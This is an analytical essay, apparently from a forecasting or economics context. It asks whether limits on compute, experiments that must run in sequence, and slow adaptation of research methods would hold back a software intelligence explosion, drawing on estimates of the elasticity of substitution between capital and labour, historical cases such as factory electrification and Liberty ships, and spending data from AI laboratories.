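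Analysis by automated researchers saves compute when it replaces a whole experiment instead of simulating it. An experiment that takes 10^22 operations uses as much compute as generating 50 billion tokens with the same model. If a million tokens of analysis could show that the experiment would fail, the laboratory would save 50,000 times the compute it used on the analysis. Forethought's note relies on savings of this kind. They depend on how well the automated researchers can predict results, and more planning can't make up for predictions that are often wrong.

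Better predictions may require smarter researchers as well as more of them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* considers a case in which efficiency improves fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, but capability does not. The tasks that need more capability then take up a growing share of the effective cost of research and eventually limit how fast it advances. If inventing a good research method is one of these tasks, a thousandfold increase in copies would speed it up only a little. Two researchers at METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, call the effect of greater capabilities on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain relationship in their model of self-improvement. They list experiments among the bottlenecks that could cause an acceleration to die down, but do not find the evidence for any of these bottlenecks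 overwhelming.

### Experiments that have to wait for each other

In the recipe model, each draw is independent, so a laboratory with enough resources could try 126 times as many recipes at once. Real researchers use the results of one experiment to plan the next. Ho and Whitfill raise this objection to standard growth models and describe an alternative by the economist Phil Trammell. His model combines research input with the current quality of software in a CES function with an elasticity of substitution below one, so a sudden increase in research has only a limited effect until the software improves.

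Trammell (2026) develops the idea further in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. He treats the effective amount of research as the smaller of the raw inputs and the amount of inputs that the available "parallelization technology" can divide up, coordinate and put back together. In his example, no number of engineers with today's tools could double the productivity of a factory that makes robots in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once, so it would count as parallelization technology. Systems that coordinate teams of AI agents also count.

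This limit is separate from a shortage of chips. More compute lets a laboratory run more series of experiments at once, but it doesn't shorten a series in which each computation has to wait for the one before. Trammell thinks automated researchers may be much easier to coordinate than humans, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and logs without training. He therefore expects that automation could cause a large one-time jump in the number of researchers a laboratory can use. After that, raising the limit further is a research problem with the same constraints as any other.

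Whether this stops an explosion depends on how fast parallelization technology improves. If it improves at least as fast as research inputs grow, the standard result holds. If it lags behind them but still improves faster than technology as a whole, the explosion happens more slowly. If it can only sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely. This resembles the comparison between θ and β, since in both cases the methods for using labour have to improve as fast as the labour grows. Trammell does not estimate how fast parallelization technology would improve in AI research, and says the question has barely been studied. He claims only that forecasts have left out this limit, not that it will delay an explosion.

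*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) takes the stricter view that insight is fundamentally serial, so extra copies don't help at all with new architectures or training paradigms. Faster thinking does help, because a system that thinks 100 times as fast as a human could fit a year of successive insights into a few days. If only speed helps, the search for new methods in Forethought's scenario would go only 30 times as fast with 900 times the labour, which means θ is 0.5.

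Even that is too optimistic if the thinking has to alternate with long experiments. If one round of work on a new method takes a week of thinking and coding followed by a week of runs, thinking 30 times as fast reduces the first week to less than six hours, but the round still takes more than seven days. Twenty rounds would take almost five months instead of nine. If using very small models cut the runs to an hour each, the same twenty rounds would take less than six days. Adaptation within days or weeks therefore requires these short runs to be informative enough to guide work on the method.

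Davidson expects a serial limit of this kind to apply to some extent. In the forum discussion of his note, he sketched a formula in which progress is roughly proportional to research effort at first but then grows only with its logarithm. The scarce resource in that case is the number of successive experiments that fit into a day, so arguments about the amount of compute do not remove the problem. But he doubts that the limit is close. Applied to other sciences, the formula implies that expanding research is useless beyond some point, which he says has never happened. He also thinks it underestimates how much researchers could improve and speed up their experiments. The formula fits only if the constants are chosen so that research gains a great deal up to today's level of effort and little beyond it.

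Serial limits also apply to training each new generation of AI systems. Forethought tested this with a version of its model in which the length of training has to halve whenever the pace of software progress doubles. The laboratory shortens training by giving up some of its software gains. If the pace would otherwise have doubled after five doublings of software, it now doubles after six. The forecasts hardly change. The chance of at least ten years of progress within one year is 19% with retraining and 17% without. This suggests that a laboratory can shorten its training runs without slowing progress much, if it can turn efficiency gains into shorter runs at the rate Forethought assumes. It can't shorten a run this way if the run already uses the smallest model that gives a reliable answer.

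### If experiments become cheaper

The calculations above hold the supply of experiments fixed along with the supply of chips. Forethought's note argues that experiments should not be held fixed, because compute matters to researchers only as a way to run them. When an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, the same cluster can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. Software progress therefore increases both inputs to research, the number of automated researchers and the number of experiments.

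Methods go out of date when labour grows faster than experiments. If both double every month, the ratio between them stays where it was after automation, so the laboratory has to adapt only once, to the original thousandfold jump. Even slow adaptation then helps quite soon. With λ = 0.5 and Jones's function as before, adaptation alone raises the pace to eight times the original after four and a half months and 14 times after a year. The growth in both inputs would raise it further.

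The argument fails if useful experiments have to be run near frontier scale, because better software does not let a fixed cluster run more of those. Labour then keeps growing relative to the number of useful experiments, and research methods have to keep adapting to the change.

Davidson's comments in the forum discussion considerably weaken his reply that near-frontier experiments became scarcer over the past decade without slowing progress. He guessed that the number of such experiments a laboratory can run has fallen only a little, while effective research labour, after allowing for duplicated work and the lower quality of later hires, has risen perhaps tenfold. At ρ = −0.4, ten times the labour with the same number of experiments still makes research about 2.4 times as fast. A sceptic would therefore also have expected growing scarcity but no halt, and Davidson accepted that this is roughly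 realistic. The past decade is consistent with both views, because labour hasn't yet outgrown near-frontier experiments by enough to tell them apart.

His other answer is that researchers could extrapolate from experiments that use ever smaller fractions of the cluster. This is more promising because laboratories can test it directly by checking whether small experiments predict the results of large ones. If they do, that would raise θ, shorten each round of experiments and let the supply of useful tests keep up with the growth of labour.

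### Set against the length of an explosion

Davidson and his co-author Tom Houlden give the most detailed forecast of how long an explosion would last in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They measure progress in years at the recent rate, counting both software and growth in compute, and then ask how many such years software alone could fit into a short period:

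| Progress at the recent rate | Chance that it fits into one year | Chance that it fits into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

The model has no adaptation period. It sets the elasticity of substitution to one from the first day and applies the whole initial speed-up at once. It also assumes that the laboratory never pauses to let humans understand what has changed, check that it is safe or assess legal risks. A laboratory that was completely changing how it does research would have an obvious reason to pause for this.

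The forecast does not depend on full adaptation, however. Forethought attributes half of recent progress to software, so making three years of overall progress from software alone takes six years' worth of software progress. At the median speed-up of eight, that takes about nine months if the pace stays constant. In Jones's 2003 function, an eightfold pace requires methods that suit only three or four times the original labour. If the search for methods needs only thinking, the recipe model reaches that point within 12 days, and the forecast would barely change. At θ = 0.4, the delay is three months with the shorter value of T0, which would take up most of a four-month explosion and a quarter of a one-year one. With the longer value, the delay is two years, and the period the forecast covers would be over by then.

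A laboratory that never adapted might still make three years of progress fairly soon. With an elasticity of 0.7 and equal weights on labour and compute, a thousandfold increase in labour would make research 4.9 times as fast, and six years of software progress would take about 15 months instead of nine. If compute has two thirds of the weight, research can be at most 2.8 times as fast, and the same progress would take more than two years. Both estimates would be longer if they accounted for ideas becoming harder to find.

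Ten years of progress within one year is much harder without adaptation, because software would have to improve on average 20 times as fast as it has recently, which is far above the short-run ceiling. In the recipe model with β = 0.7, a laboratory reaches that pace after 26 days if the search needs only thinking, even with the longer T0. At θ = 0.4, it takes six months with the shorter T0 and four and a half years with the longer one. In the six-month case, the laboratory would have to exceed that pace for the rest of the year to reach the required average.

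## How long adjustment has taken in other industries

Economists have measured how fast factories adapt, but nobody has done this for AI laboratories. Davidson expects the elasticity of substitution to rise over time and end up near 1, partly on the basis of such factory measurements. Evidence from manufacturing supports the rise, but most careful long-run estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour are between 0.3 and 0.9.

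The elasticity is hard to measure because prices and technology change together. If wages rise and factories install more machines per worker, the factories may be reacting to the wages or buying better machines that would have paid off anyway. Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez proved in 1978 that data on output, inputs and marginal products cannot separate these explanations without further assumptions. Many studies therefore use differences in wages or machine prices that are unrelated to technology.

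### Factories in high-wage and low-wage areas

The 0.7 figure that Erdil and Barnett apply to AI research comes from Oberfield and Raval (2021), *Micro Data and Macro Technology*. They use the US Census of Manufactures, which covers more than 180,000 plants every five years. Plants in different areas pay about the same for machinery, so a plant in a high-wage area has a reason to use more of it per worker than a similar plant in a lower-wage area. The wage gaps persist (the correlation between local wages in 1990 and 2000 was 0.93), so plants have had time to replace their equipment.

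For the average plant, the elasticity is between 0.3 and 0.5. Some areas might have high wages because their plants or workers are unusual, so Oberfield and Raval repeated the estimate using only wage differences caused by climate and landscape, or by the growth of local industries outside manufacturing. The results ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6.

Manufacturing as a whole has a higher elasticity than its plants, between 0.5 and 0.7, because higher wages also shift business towards plants that use little labour. In its simplest form, the relationship is

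σ_total = (1 − χ)σ_plant + χε

Here ε measures how readily business moves between plants when their costs change, and χ measures how much capital's share of costs varies between plants. χ is 0 if the share is the same at every plant and 1 if every plant uses only capital or only labour. In 1987, χ averaged about 0.1 within industries and ε about 2.9, which made the elasticity higher for the average industry (0.68) than for the average plant (0.43).

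A laboratory with several lines of research could gain more from such shifts. Some lines need huge test runs, while others, such as writing better software around an existing model, need little compute. Suppose compute makes up a quarter of the cost of half the research and three quarters of the cost of the rest. Then χ is 0.25, and with the other values from manufacturing, the laboratory's elasticity is 1.05, although each line's is only 0.43. This supports Davidson's point that AI can improve by many routes, provided progress on one route can readily replace progress on another. The benefit would fade once the laboratory had moved nearly all its effort to the routes that need little compute, because the routes still in use would then have similar compute needs.

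Davidson's objection that most published estimates cover short periods does not apply to this one, since the plants had years to adjust. But the estimate leaves out invention. Plants in every area can choose from the same machines and methods, so comparing them does not show what engineers would invent if wages rose everywhere. Oberfield and Raval add invention in a separate model, where an elasticity that starts below 1 ends up between its starting value and 1. Long-run adjustment in AI research includes discovering new methods, so their range of 0.5 to 0.7 is better read as a lower limit on the long-run value in manufacturing. The model does not determine how long the inventions take.

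They also followed individual plants from one census to the next. The elasticity was 0.21 in response to current wages and 0.34 after full adjustment, so plants had made about 60% of the eventual change by the first census after wages changed. If that took between two and a half and five years, the plants closed the remaining gap at a rate of roughly 0.2 to 0.4 a year. This rate is only approximate because the short-run elasticity has a standard error of 0.09.

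Davidson's objection that such data cover only small changes applies here. At an elasticity of 0.5, a plant that pays 20% more for labour uses only about 10% more capital per worker.

### Slow movements in 35 industries

*The Substitution Elasticity, Factor Shares, Long-Run Growth, and the Low-Frequency Panel Model* (Chirinko and Mallick, 2014) compares growth in capital per unit of output with growth in the price of capital across 35 US industries from 1960 to 2005. To separate the long run from the short run, it uses a seven-year weighted average that smooths out most fluctuations lasting less than eight years.

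The estimated elasticity was 0.19 with only the short fluctuations, 0.23 with unfiltered data and 0.41 with only the slow movements. Raising the cut-off from eight years to ten, twenty or more hardly changed it. This is weak evidence that adjustment is complete within eight years, because a seven-year average treats the data in much the same way at all these cut-offs and could easily miss a change of methods that takes several decades.

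Errors in the data could have pushed the estimate down, but for the true elasticity to be 1, they would have to account for about 60% of the variation in the filtered price of capital. Chirinko and Mallick consider that unreasonable. The assumption that all industries have the same elasticity affects the estimate more. When they dropped this assumption and weighted each industry by its capital, the average elasticity rose to 0.66. For construction, transport, communications, trade, finance and services as a group, it was 0.86.

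The last column below shows the ceiling on the pace of AI research if its elasticity had the same long-run value and labour and compute had equal weights.

| Estimate | Short run | Long run | Ceiling at the long-run value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oberfield and Raval, changes within plants | 0.21 | 0.34 | 1.4 |
| Oberfield and Raval, all manufacturing | – | 0.5 to 0.7 | 2 to 5 |
| Chirinko and Mallick, one value for all industries | 0.19 | 0.41 | 1.6 |
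| Chirinko and Mallick, a value for each industry | – | 0.66 | 3.8 |
| Chirinko and Mallick, six mainly service industries | – | 0.86 | 64 |

The long-run elasticity is well above the short-run one wherever a study reports both, but in most rows the ceiling rises only slightly. Raising the elasticity from 0.2 to 0.4 lifts the ceiling from 1.2 to 1.6. Adaptation of the size seen in manufacturing would therefore do little to support an explosion, unless AI research starts from a higher elasticity than manufacturing does. The last row shows how much the result depends on the kind of work, but its figure comes from what the study calls an informal examination, and none of the six industries is a research laboratory.

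### Hundreds of estimates together

Published estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor average close to 1, the value Cobb-Douglas assumes, partly because of selective publication. In *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2021) collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies and found a mean of 0.9. A negative elasticity makes no sense, so researchers tend to discard negative estimates when noisy data produce them. The same noise also produces estimates that are much too high, but these look plausible enough to publish. Correcting for this selection lowers the mean to 0.5. Giving more weight to the methods that Gechert and colleagues consider best lowers it to 0.3, with an upper bound of 0.6.

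They also looked for a preference for Cobb-Douglas. Among studies where a weak result implies an elasticity of 1, more estimates were barely consistent with 1 than were barely significantly below it. That comparison uses at most a dozen estimates.

The corrected averages may also be too low for the long run. About 70% of the estimates are meant to be long-run ones but come from methods that don't separate long-run changes from short-run fluctuations. Chirinko and Mallick's results suggest that including short-run fluctuations can reduce an estimate by almost half.

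Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke (2020), in *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy*, combined 2,419 estimates from 77 studies and put the long-run elasticity for the whole economy between 0.45 and 0.87. They attribute most of the disagreement between studies to how each one models technical change, whereas Gechert and colleagues find that the modelling choice has little systematic effect. Both groups reject an elasticity of 1.

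Some well-known estimates are higher. Karabarbounis and Neiman estimated 1.25 by comparing trends across countries, and Thomas Piketty's estimates run from 1.3 to 1.6. Gechert and colleagues consider comparisons across countries less reliable than those across industries, because countries differ in many ways that affect both wages and the use of capital.

### Whether a long run of 1 could stay hidden

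An economy could have a long-run elasticity of 1 and still produce lower estimates if firms are always partway through adjusting. León-Ledesma and Satchi tested this with their model, in which firms pay to switch technology. They set the short-run elasticity at 0.2 and the long-run elasticity at 1, simulated data, and estimated the elasticity with a standard regression. The estimate was 0.6, within the usual range for real data.

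León-Ledesma and Satchi used US data on productivity and hours worked between 1948 and 2013 to estimate how much output firms lose when they switch technology. A firm that changes the relative efficiency of its labour and capital by 1% in a quarter loses about 0.1% of that quarter's output, and one that changes it by 10% loses about 9.5%. They plot the adjustment over 15 years without saying when it finishes, but their equations imply that after a small, permanent change in capital per worker, firms close half of the gap between their technology and the best one in about ten months, and 90% of it in a little under three years.

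This is much faster than the plants in the census adjusted. It also fits poorly with Chirinko and Mallick's results. If firms were nearly finished within three years and the long-run elasticity were 1, movements lasting eight years or more should give an estimate close to 1, but they gave 0.41. Either adjustment is slower than the model implies or the long-run elasticity is below 1. The model cannot show which, because León-Ledesma and Satchi assume the long-run value of 1 rather than estimate it.

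These adjustment speeds can stand in for λ, the rate at which a laboratory's methods catch up with its labour. In the earlier example, where labour doubles every month, research is 64 times as fast after a year if methods are fully adapted. It is about 16 times as fast if λ is 0.8 a year, as in León-Ledesma and Satchi's model, and 7 to 10 times as fast if methods adapt at the speed of the census plants. So a laboratory that adapted no faster than ordinary firms would lose most of the benefit of its new labour in the first year.

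The comparison extrapolates far beyond the evidence. In León-Ledesma and Satchi's formula, a firm that doubled the relative efficiency of its inputs in one quarter would lose almost all its output. The formula works for the small fluctuations they fitted it to but gives no sensible result for a thousandfold change. The model also leaves out discovery, so we have to rely on historical evidence for cases where people had to work out new ways of producing.

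### Electric motors in American factories

A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned shafts under the ceilings. Belts ran from the shafts down to the machines. Builders built factories with several floors to keep the shafts short, and managers placed machines near the shafts, even if materials then had to move back and forth.

Warren Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983) describes how factories added electric motors to this system. At first a factory replaced its steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts. Later it used several motors, each driving a group of machines (group drive), and finally a separate motor for each machine (unit drive). With unit drive, a factory could spread out on one floor, arrange its machines in the order of the work and stop one without stopping the others. Engineers argued about the merits of group and unit drive throughout the first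 quarter of the twentieth century.

American factories first used electric motors in about 1884. In 1899, motors still provided less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery. Their share reached about half by 1920 and 78% in 1929.

The productivity gain from electric motors came 35 to 45 years after the first motors. Paul David notes in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that productivity in American manufacturing, measured as output relative to labour and capital combined, grew about five percentage points a year faster in 1919–29 than in the decade before. The spread of electric motors statistically accounts for about half of this acceleration.

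David says the pace was slow before the 1920s largely because replacing old factories that still worked was unprofitable. The new layout therefore spread first in growing industries that were putting up new buildings anyway. Factories also needed cheap power from central stations, as well as architects and electrical engineers with experience of the new designs, who could learn only by working out the details in many kinds of plant.

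### Cotton mills in France

Spinning machines moved French cotton workers out of their homes and into mills. *Technology Adoption and Productivity Growth* (Réka Juhász, Mara Squicciarini and Nico Voigtländer, 2020) compares plant records from the early 1800s with records from around 1840. It uses metalworking and papermaking as controls, since both also received new technology in this period but had long been based in plants.

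Early cotton mills differed widely in productivity, and many were very unproductive despite having the new machines. Over the following decades the worst mills disappeared and productivity rose strongly. In the other two industries, productivity rose more evenly across good and bad plants. Juhász, Squicciarini and Voigtländer conclude that mill owners had to work out by trial and error how to organise a mill, and that later entrants learned from earlier ones.

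This case is closer to an AI laboratory's situation than electrification is, because the mills were new and old buildings were not the main obstacle. The industry still took about four decades to reach high productivity throughout. Much of that time went into replacing badly organised firms, since mills that started with a poor design often closed without correcting it.

### Liberty ships

American shipyards adjusted much faster during the Second World War. In April 1941 a yard in Baltimore began work on the first Liberty ship, a standard cargo vessel, and delivered it 244 days later. Within about two years, the average ship took around six weeks. In *Productivity Changes in Selected Wartime Shipbuilding Programs* (1945), Allan Searle found that the labour per ship fell by 12 to 24% each time the number of ships built doubled.

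Employment in American shipyards also rose from under 200,000 in 1940 to well over a million in 1943, and most of the new workers had never built a ship. The yards adapted to them by welding hulls instead of riveting them, assembling large sections away from the slipway, and teaching each new worker a narrow task instead of a whole trade.

The Liberty shipbuilders avoided several common causes of delay because they already knew how to weld and prefabricate, many of the yards were new, and the government paid for the yards and gave them all the same design. Better methods also explain only part of the gain. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson, 2001) found that earlier studies had overstated the role of learning, because the yards received more equipment as the war went on and gave up some quality for speed. An AI lab with a fixed stock of chips would have no equivalent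 of that extra equipment.

### Which of these delays an AI laboratory would have

The largest cause of delay in electrification was the cost of scrapping buildings and machines that still worked. AI laboratories would mostly avoid this problem, because they can run new kinds of experiments on their old chips, and automated researchers could rewrite the code that runs on them. The delay would return if the best compute-saving methods needed a different kind of chip, and faster thinking would do little to shorten the wait for new hardware.

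The time spent training new staff would shrink the most. Each engineer needed years of practice to learn how to lay out an electric factory. Trammell notes that new copies of an automated researcher would start with the knowledge of the original. Human managers who have to understand and approve the change would still learn at human speed.

Differences between firms account for much of the time adjustment took in the French case and for part of the elasticity in manufacturing. An intelligence explosion could happen within a single laboratory, so it wouldn't have to wait for bad firms to close and better ones to replace them. But the variety of French mills also helped the industry discover what worked. A laboratory that moved all its researchers to one promising method could get stuck with a poor one, as many mill owners did. It could avoid this by giving different methods to different teams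 and comparing their results, though this would use some compute.

The time it takes to find the right method is the delay most likely to remain. Faster thinking would shorten the part spent designing, arguing and interpreting results. In the factories, mills and shipyards, the people who did this work did not come to think faster, and the new workers mostly took no part in it. Automated researchers would be the new labour and would also design the new methods, which did not happen in any of these cases, so history gives no direct measure of how much time they would save.

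Trying methods out would still take time. The shipyards' improvement depended more on how many ships they had built than on how much time had passed. They built about 2,700 Liberty ships in 18 yards, an average of 150 per yard. Suppose, for illustration, that a laboratory needed 150 trials in a row to work out a new way of doing research. The trials would take six days at an hour each, five months at a day each, and almost three years at a week each.

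## Estimates from AI laboratories' spending and staff

Since 2012, the computing power available to each researcher at AI laboratories has grown by several orders of magnitude, and the laboratories have changed almost everything about how they work. Their spending and staff numbers are therefore the most direct evidence of how well compute and labour can replace each other in AI research. However, measured in raw computing power, this change was the opposite of what would happen in a software intelligence explosion, when labour would become abundant and compute scarce.

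### Compute per employee at four laboratories

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* contains the first estimate of the elasticity for AI research itself. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu collected 27 observations, each for one firm in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They assume that each firm picks the cheapest combination of compute and staff for the research it wants to do. In that case

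ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/r) + constant

where K is research compute, H is headcount, w is the wage and r is the price of a unit of compute. The method needs no measure of research output, only inputs and prices.

Using raw compute, Whitfill and Wu estimate σ at 2.58, which would make compute and labour strong substitutes. When they replace raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a firm can run, which depends on research compute divided by training compute, the estimate falls to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

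An invented example shows how the same firm can produce both answers. Suppose wages stay the same, the price of compute halves, and the firm gives each researcher four times as much compute. Compute per researcher quadrupled when its price halved, so σ is 2. But suppose the firm's largest training runs also grew fourfold. An experiment that uses 1% as much compute as the largest run now costs twice what it did, yet each researcher still runs as many of these experiments as before. Measured this way, σ is 0, because the doubled price did not reduce the number of experiments per researcher.

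The gap between the two versions remains in every variation that Whitfill and Wu tried:

| Data or method | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to isolate price effects | 2.77 | 0.13 |

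They describe all these results as qualitatively similar, but the estimates in the raw-compute column are less robust than this suggests. The figure for 2020 onwards has a standard error of 0.67, so it could easily be 1. Calculating compute prices differently lowers the estimate to 0.89, which would make the inputs complements rather than substitutes.

The second column contains almost no information about experiments. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at one third of training compute for every firm in every year, a ratio that the news site The Information reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same in 2014 as in 2024. The regression also holds training compute constant, so only headcount can vary. The estimate of −0.10 therefore means that, at a given amount of training compute, firms employed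 about 0.1% more people when wages were 1% higher relative to compute prices. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate "could be badly wrong" if the ratio has changed a lot.

More recent figures differ greatly from one third. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the final runs behind released models took 9.6% of research and development compute spending at OpenAI, and 22.6% and 12.3% at two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. Everything else, including experiments, cost between three and nine times as much as the final runs. This ratio also changes over time, which can affect the estimates of σ, whereas an error by the same factor every year would only shift the constant. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's research and development compute spending at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025, although the final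 run for GPT-5 used less compute than the one for GPT-4.5.

Whitfill and Wu's paper is best read as showing that the answer depends on whether researchers need near-frontier experiments, but its data are not enough to determine whether they do. Whitfill and Wu point out that if raw compute were the right measure, adding training compute to the regression should not have changed the estimate, which seems to favor the second version. However, training compute appears on both sides of that regression, and errors in it would pull the estimate down even if raw compute were the right measure.

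### What yearly data can measure

Between 2014 and 2024, laboratories hired staff and bought chips every year while moving from small image classifiers and game-playing systems to large language models. Their methods were still changing throughout this period, so the data do not cleanly measure either the short-run or the long-run elasticity.

The estimates are probably closer to the long-run elasticity than the short-run one, because compute became cheaper relative to wages throughout the period. When prices move steadily in one direction, a firm that adapts slowly stays a roughly constant distance behind the best mix. The regression's constant absorbs that distance, so the slope comes close to the long-run value. But a steady trend also makes it impossible to separate substitution from other changes over the same period. During this decade, laboratories learned that bigger models trained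 on more data reliably perform better, which was a reason to buy more compute per researcher at any price. Counting those purchases as a response to cheaper compute overstates σ.

If firms adapt slowly, a shorter period should give a lower estimate, and the estimates for 2020 onwards are lower in both columns. With 16 observations and large standard errors, this is only weak evidence of slow adaptation.

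In a forum discussion of their work, the two economists accepted that the costs of growing quickly could bias the result. A firm that wants to double its staff may not be able to recruit and train enough people in a year, so its headcount reflects those limits as well as wages. They thought these costs might have mattered most between 2021 and 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic were expanding fastest. They also thought that controlling for the previous year's headcount might correct part of the bias.

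One participant guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would multiply its output by 1.5, while doubling its chips would multiply it by only 1.18. If those guesses were right, a firm that minimised its costs would spend about two and a half times as much on researchers as on compute. The economists' best figures, for OpenAI in 2024, were about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute. Either the guesses are wrong or laboratories are far from the cheapest mix of researchers and compute, which would violate the regression's main assumption.

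The economists also agreed that σ may change over time. They had in mind a decline, in which an explosion starts and then fizzles out once σ drops below 1. Adaptation of research methods would instead make σ rise. A single estimate from eleven years of data averages over both kinds of change.

These data also include no period when a laboratory had to work with a fixed amount of compute, and no researchers who think faster than humans. Compute budgets are still growing. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget according to Epoch AI.

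### Greenblatt's objection from history

Ryan Greenblatt argues that the history of AI is hard to reconcile with a low elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor. He estimates that the compute available for experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude since AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that drew wide attention to deep learning, while the number of people working on frontier AI has grown by three or perhaps four. If the two inputs were poor substitutes, one should long ago have limited progress and left the other nearly worthless, but laboratories still pay heavily for both.

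The CES formula shows how strong this objection is. Suppose that labour and compute have equal weight today, so that 1% more of either speeds up research by 0.5%. In 2012, compute was smaller by a factor of 10^8 and labour by a factor of 10^3. At that time, 1% more labour would have sped up research by only 0.01% at ρ = −0.4 (the manufacturing estimate), 0.09% at ρ = −0.2 and 0.24% at ρ = −0.1. The manufacturing estimate therefore implies that hiring more AI researchers in 2012 would have achieved almost nothing. Greenblatt doubts this. He thinks extra labour would obviously have brought serious returns three or four years ago, when laboratories had a hundredth of today's compute. He adds that if the elasticity were low, compute's share of budgets should shrink as chips get cheaper, which has not happened.

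Davidson accepted the objection for raw compute, and said it made him more confident that ρ is above −0.2 in that version of the formula. He defended the sceptics by counting near-frontier experiments instead. By that measure, the ratio between the two inputs has changed by about one order of magnitude rather than five. The budget argument also fails, because a laboratory has to keep spending more on compute just to run the same number of these experiments.

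Greenblatt's other argument does not depend on how anyone counts compute. He imagines a company with OpenAI's resources whose employees think ten times slower than humans and are at best as good as OpenAI's median technical employee. He expects it to progress perhaps ten times more slowly than OpenAI. If so, employees who were ten times faster, and all as good as the best, should speed up OpenAI about tenfold, unless the benefits of better labour stop exactly at today's level. Davidson called this probably the strongest argument against the near-frontier version. A sceptic can answer that the slow company could not write enough code to keep its chips busy, so compute would not limit it, whereas real researchers constantly ask for more compute. Davidson thought this possible but not very plausible, since even the slow company could use spare chips to search automatically through many designs.

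Greenblatt describes a model that his objection would not rule out, and he considers it somewhat plausible. In this model, more compute always helps, but more labour multiplies the benefit only up to some limit. If the model is right, growing compute could have kept research moving for 13 years, and the limit would appear only when labour grew without more compute.

Even if Greenblatt is right about the elasticity, his evidence covers adjustment over 13 years. On his figures, compute per unit of labour grew about 2.4-fold a year, so a thousandfold change in that ratio took nearly eight years, whereas a software intelligence explosion could bring a change of that size in weeks.

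The history of AI is equally consistent with laboratories having adapted their methods within weeks throughout this period and with their having always been two years behind. Under Jones's production function from 2003, with equal weights and ρ = −0.4, a laboratory whose mix changes 2.4-fold a year loses almost no research output if its methods lag by a month, and about 14% if they lag by two years. Nobody could detect a 14% loss in the record of AI progress, since published estimates of the yearly gain in software efficiency run from threefold to tenfold. Yet the same two-year lag eventually removes 99.9% of output in the earlier example where labour doubles every month. Counting near-frontier experiments makes the history even less informative about how fast laboratories adapt, because the mix then changed only about tenfold in a decade.

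### Returns to research with compute fixed

A high elasticity is not enough for an explosion, because ideas also get harder to find. Whitfill and Wu combine the two conditions in an equation for software quality A:

dA/dt = θA^φ × F(K, L)^λ

θ is a constant, F is the CES function, and λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated work. The exponent φ is above 1 if proportional improvements get easier as software gets better, and below 1 if they get harder. With compute fixed and automated researchers doing the work, progress explodes under these conditions, where γ is the weight on compute:

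| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | φ > 1 |
| Exactly 1 | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 |
| Above 1 | φ + λ > 1 |

The first condition is so demanding that, if it held, even a fixed number of human researchers could cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. All three conditions concern the eventual outcome, so they depend on the long-run elasticity, σ. If adaptation raises σ from 0.7 to 1 within months, the second condition applies and the early bottleneck causes only a delay. If σ settles at 0.85, the first condition applies, however quickly σ reached that value.

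The table assumes that better software does not reduce the compute needed for each experiment. When Davidson objected to this in the forum discussion, the economists agreed that an explosion could happen even with σ below 1 if software progress let the same amount of compute run more experiments as well as more automated researchers.

Ho and Whitfill estimated how far the second condition is from holding. They measure returns to research by how many times software efficiency doubles when research inputs double once. If the returns are above 1 and inputs grow along with software, progress accelerates. For OpenAI between 2022 and 2025 they calculate

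r = g_A / [ε g_K + (1 − ε) g_L]

where g_A, g_K and g_L are the yearly growth rates of software efficiency, compute and staff, and ε is the weight on compute. They use continuous growth rates of 1.1, 1.3 and 0.85. They take ε from compute's share of research spending, on the reasoning that a firm in a competitive market spends on each input in proportion to what it contributes. Their range for that share is 0.59 to 0.75, with 0.67 as the central value, so r comes to about 0.96. Their other method uses counts of published papers in place of staff and compute, and gives higher returns.

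The table shows what remains of these returns after the two-thirds cut for fixed compute. The last row applies the same penalty to an estimate from Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*:

| Estimate | Returns without a compute penalty | Returns with compute fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, from papers | 1.89 | 0.63 |
| Computer vision, from papers | 1.26 | 0.42 |
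| OpenAI's compute and staff | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| Tadepalli, inference efficiency | 1.07 | 0.36 |

Faster adaptation would not change these figures, because σ = 1 already assumes that laboratories have fully adapted in Jones's sense. A thousandfold increase in labour would still make research ten times as fast at first, and the pace would then decline as ideas got harder to find. To avoid that decline, adaptation would have to raise σ above 1 or reduce the compute each experiment needs.

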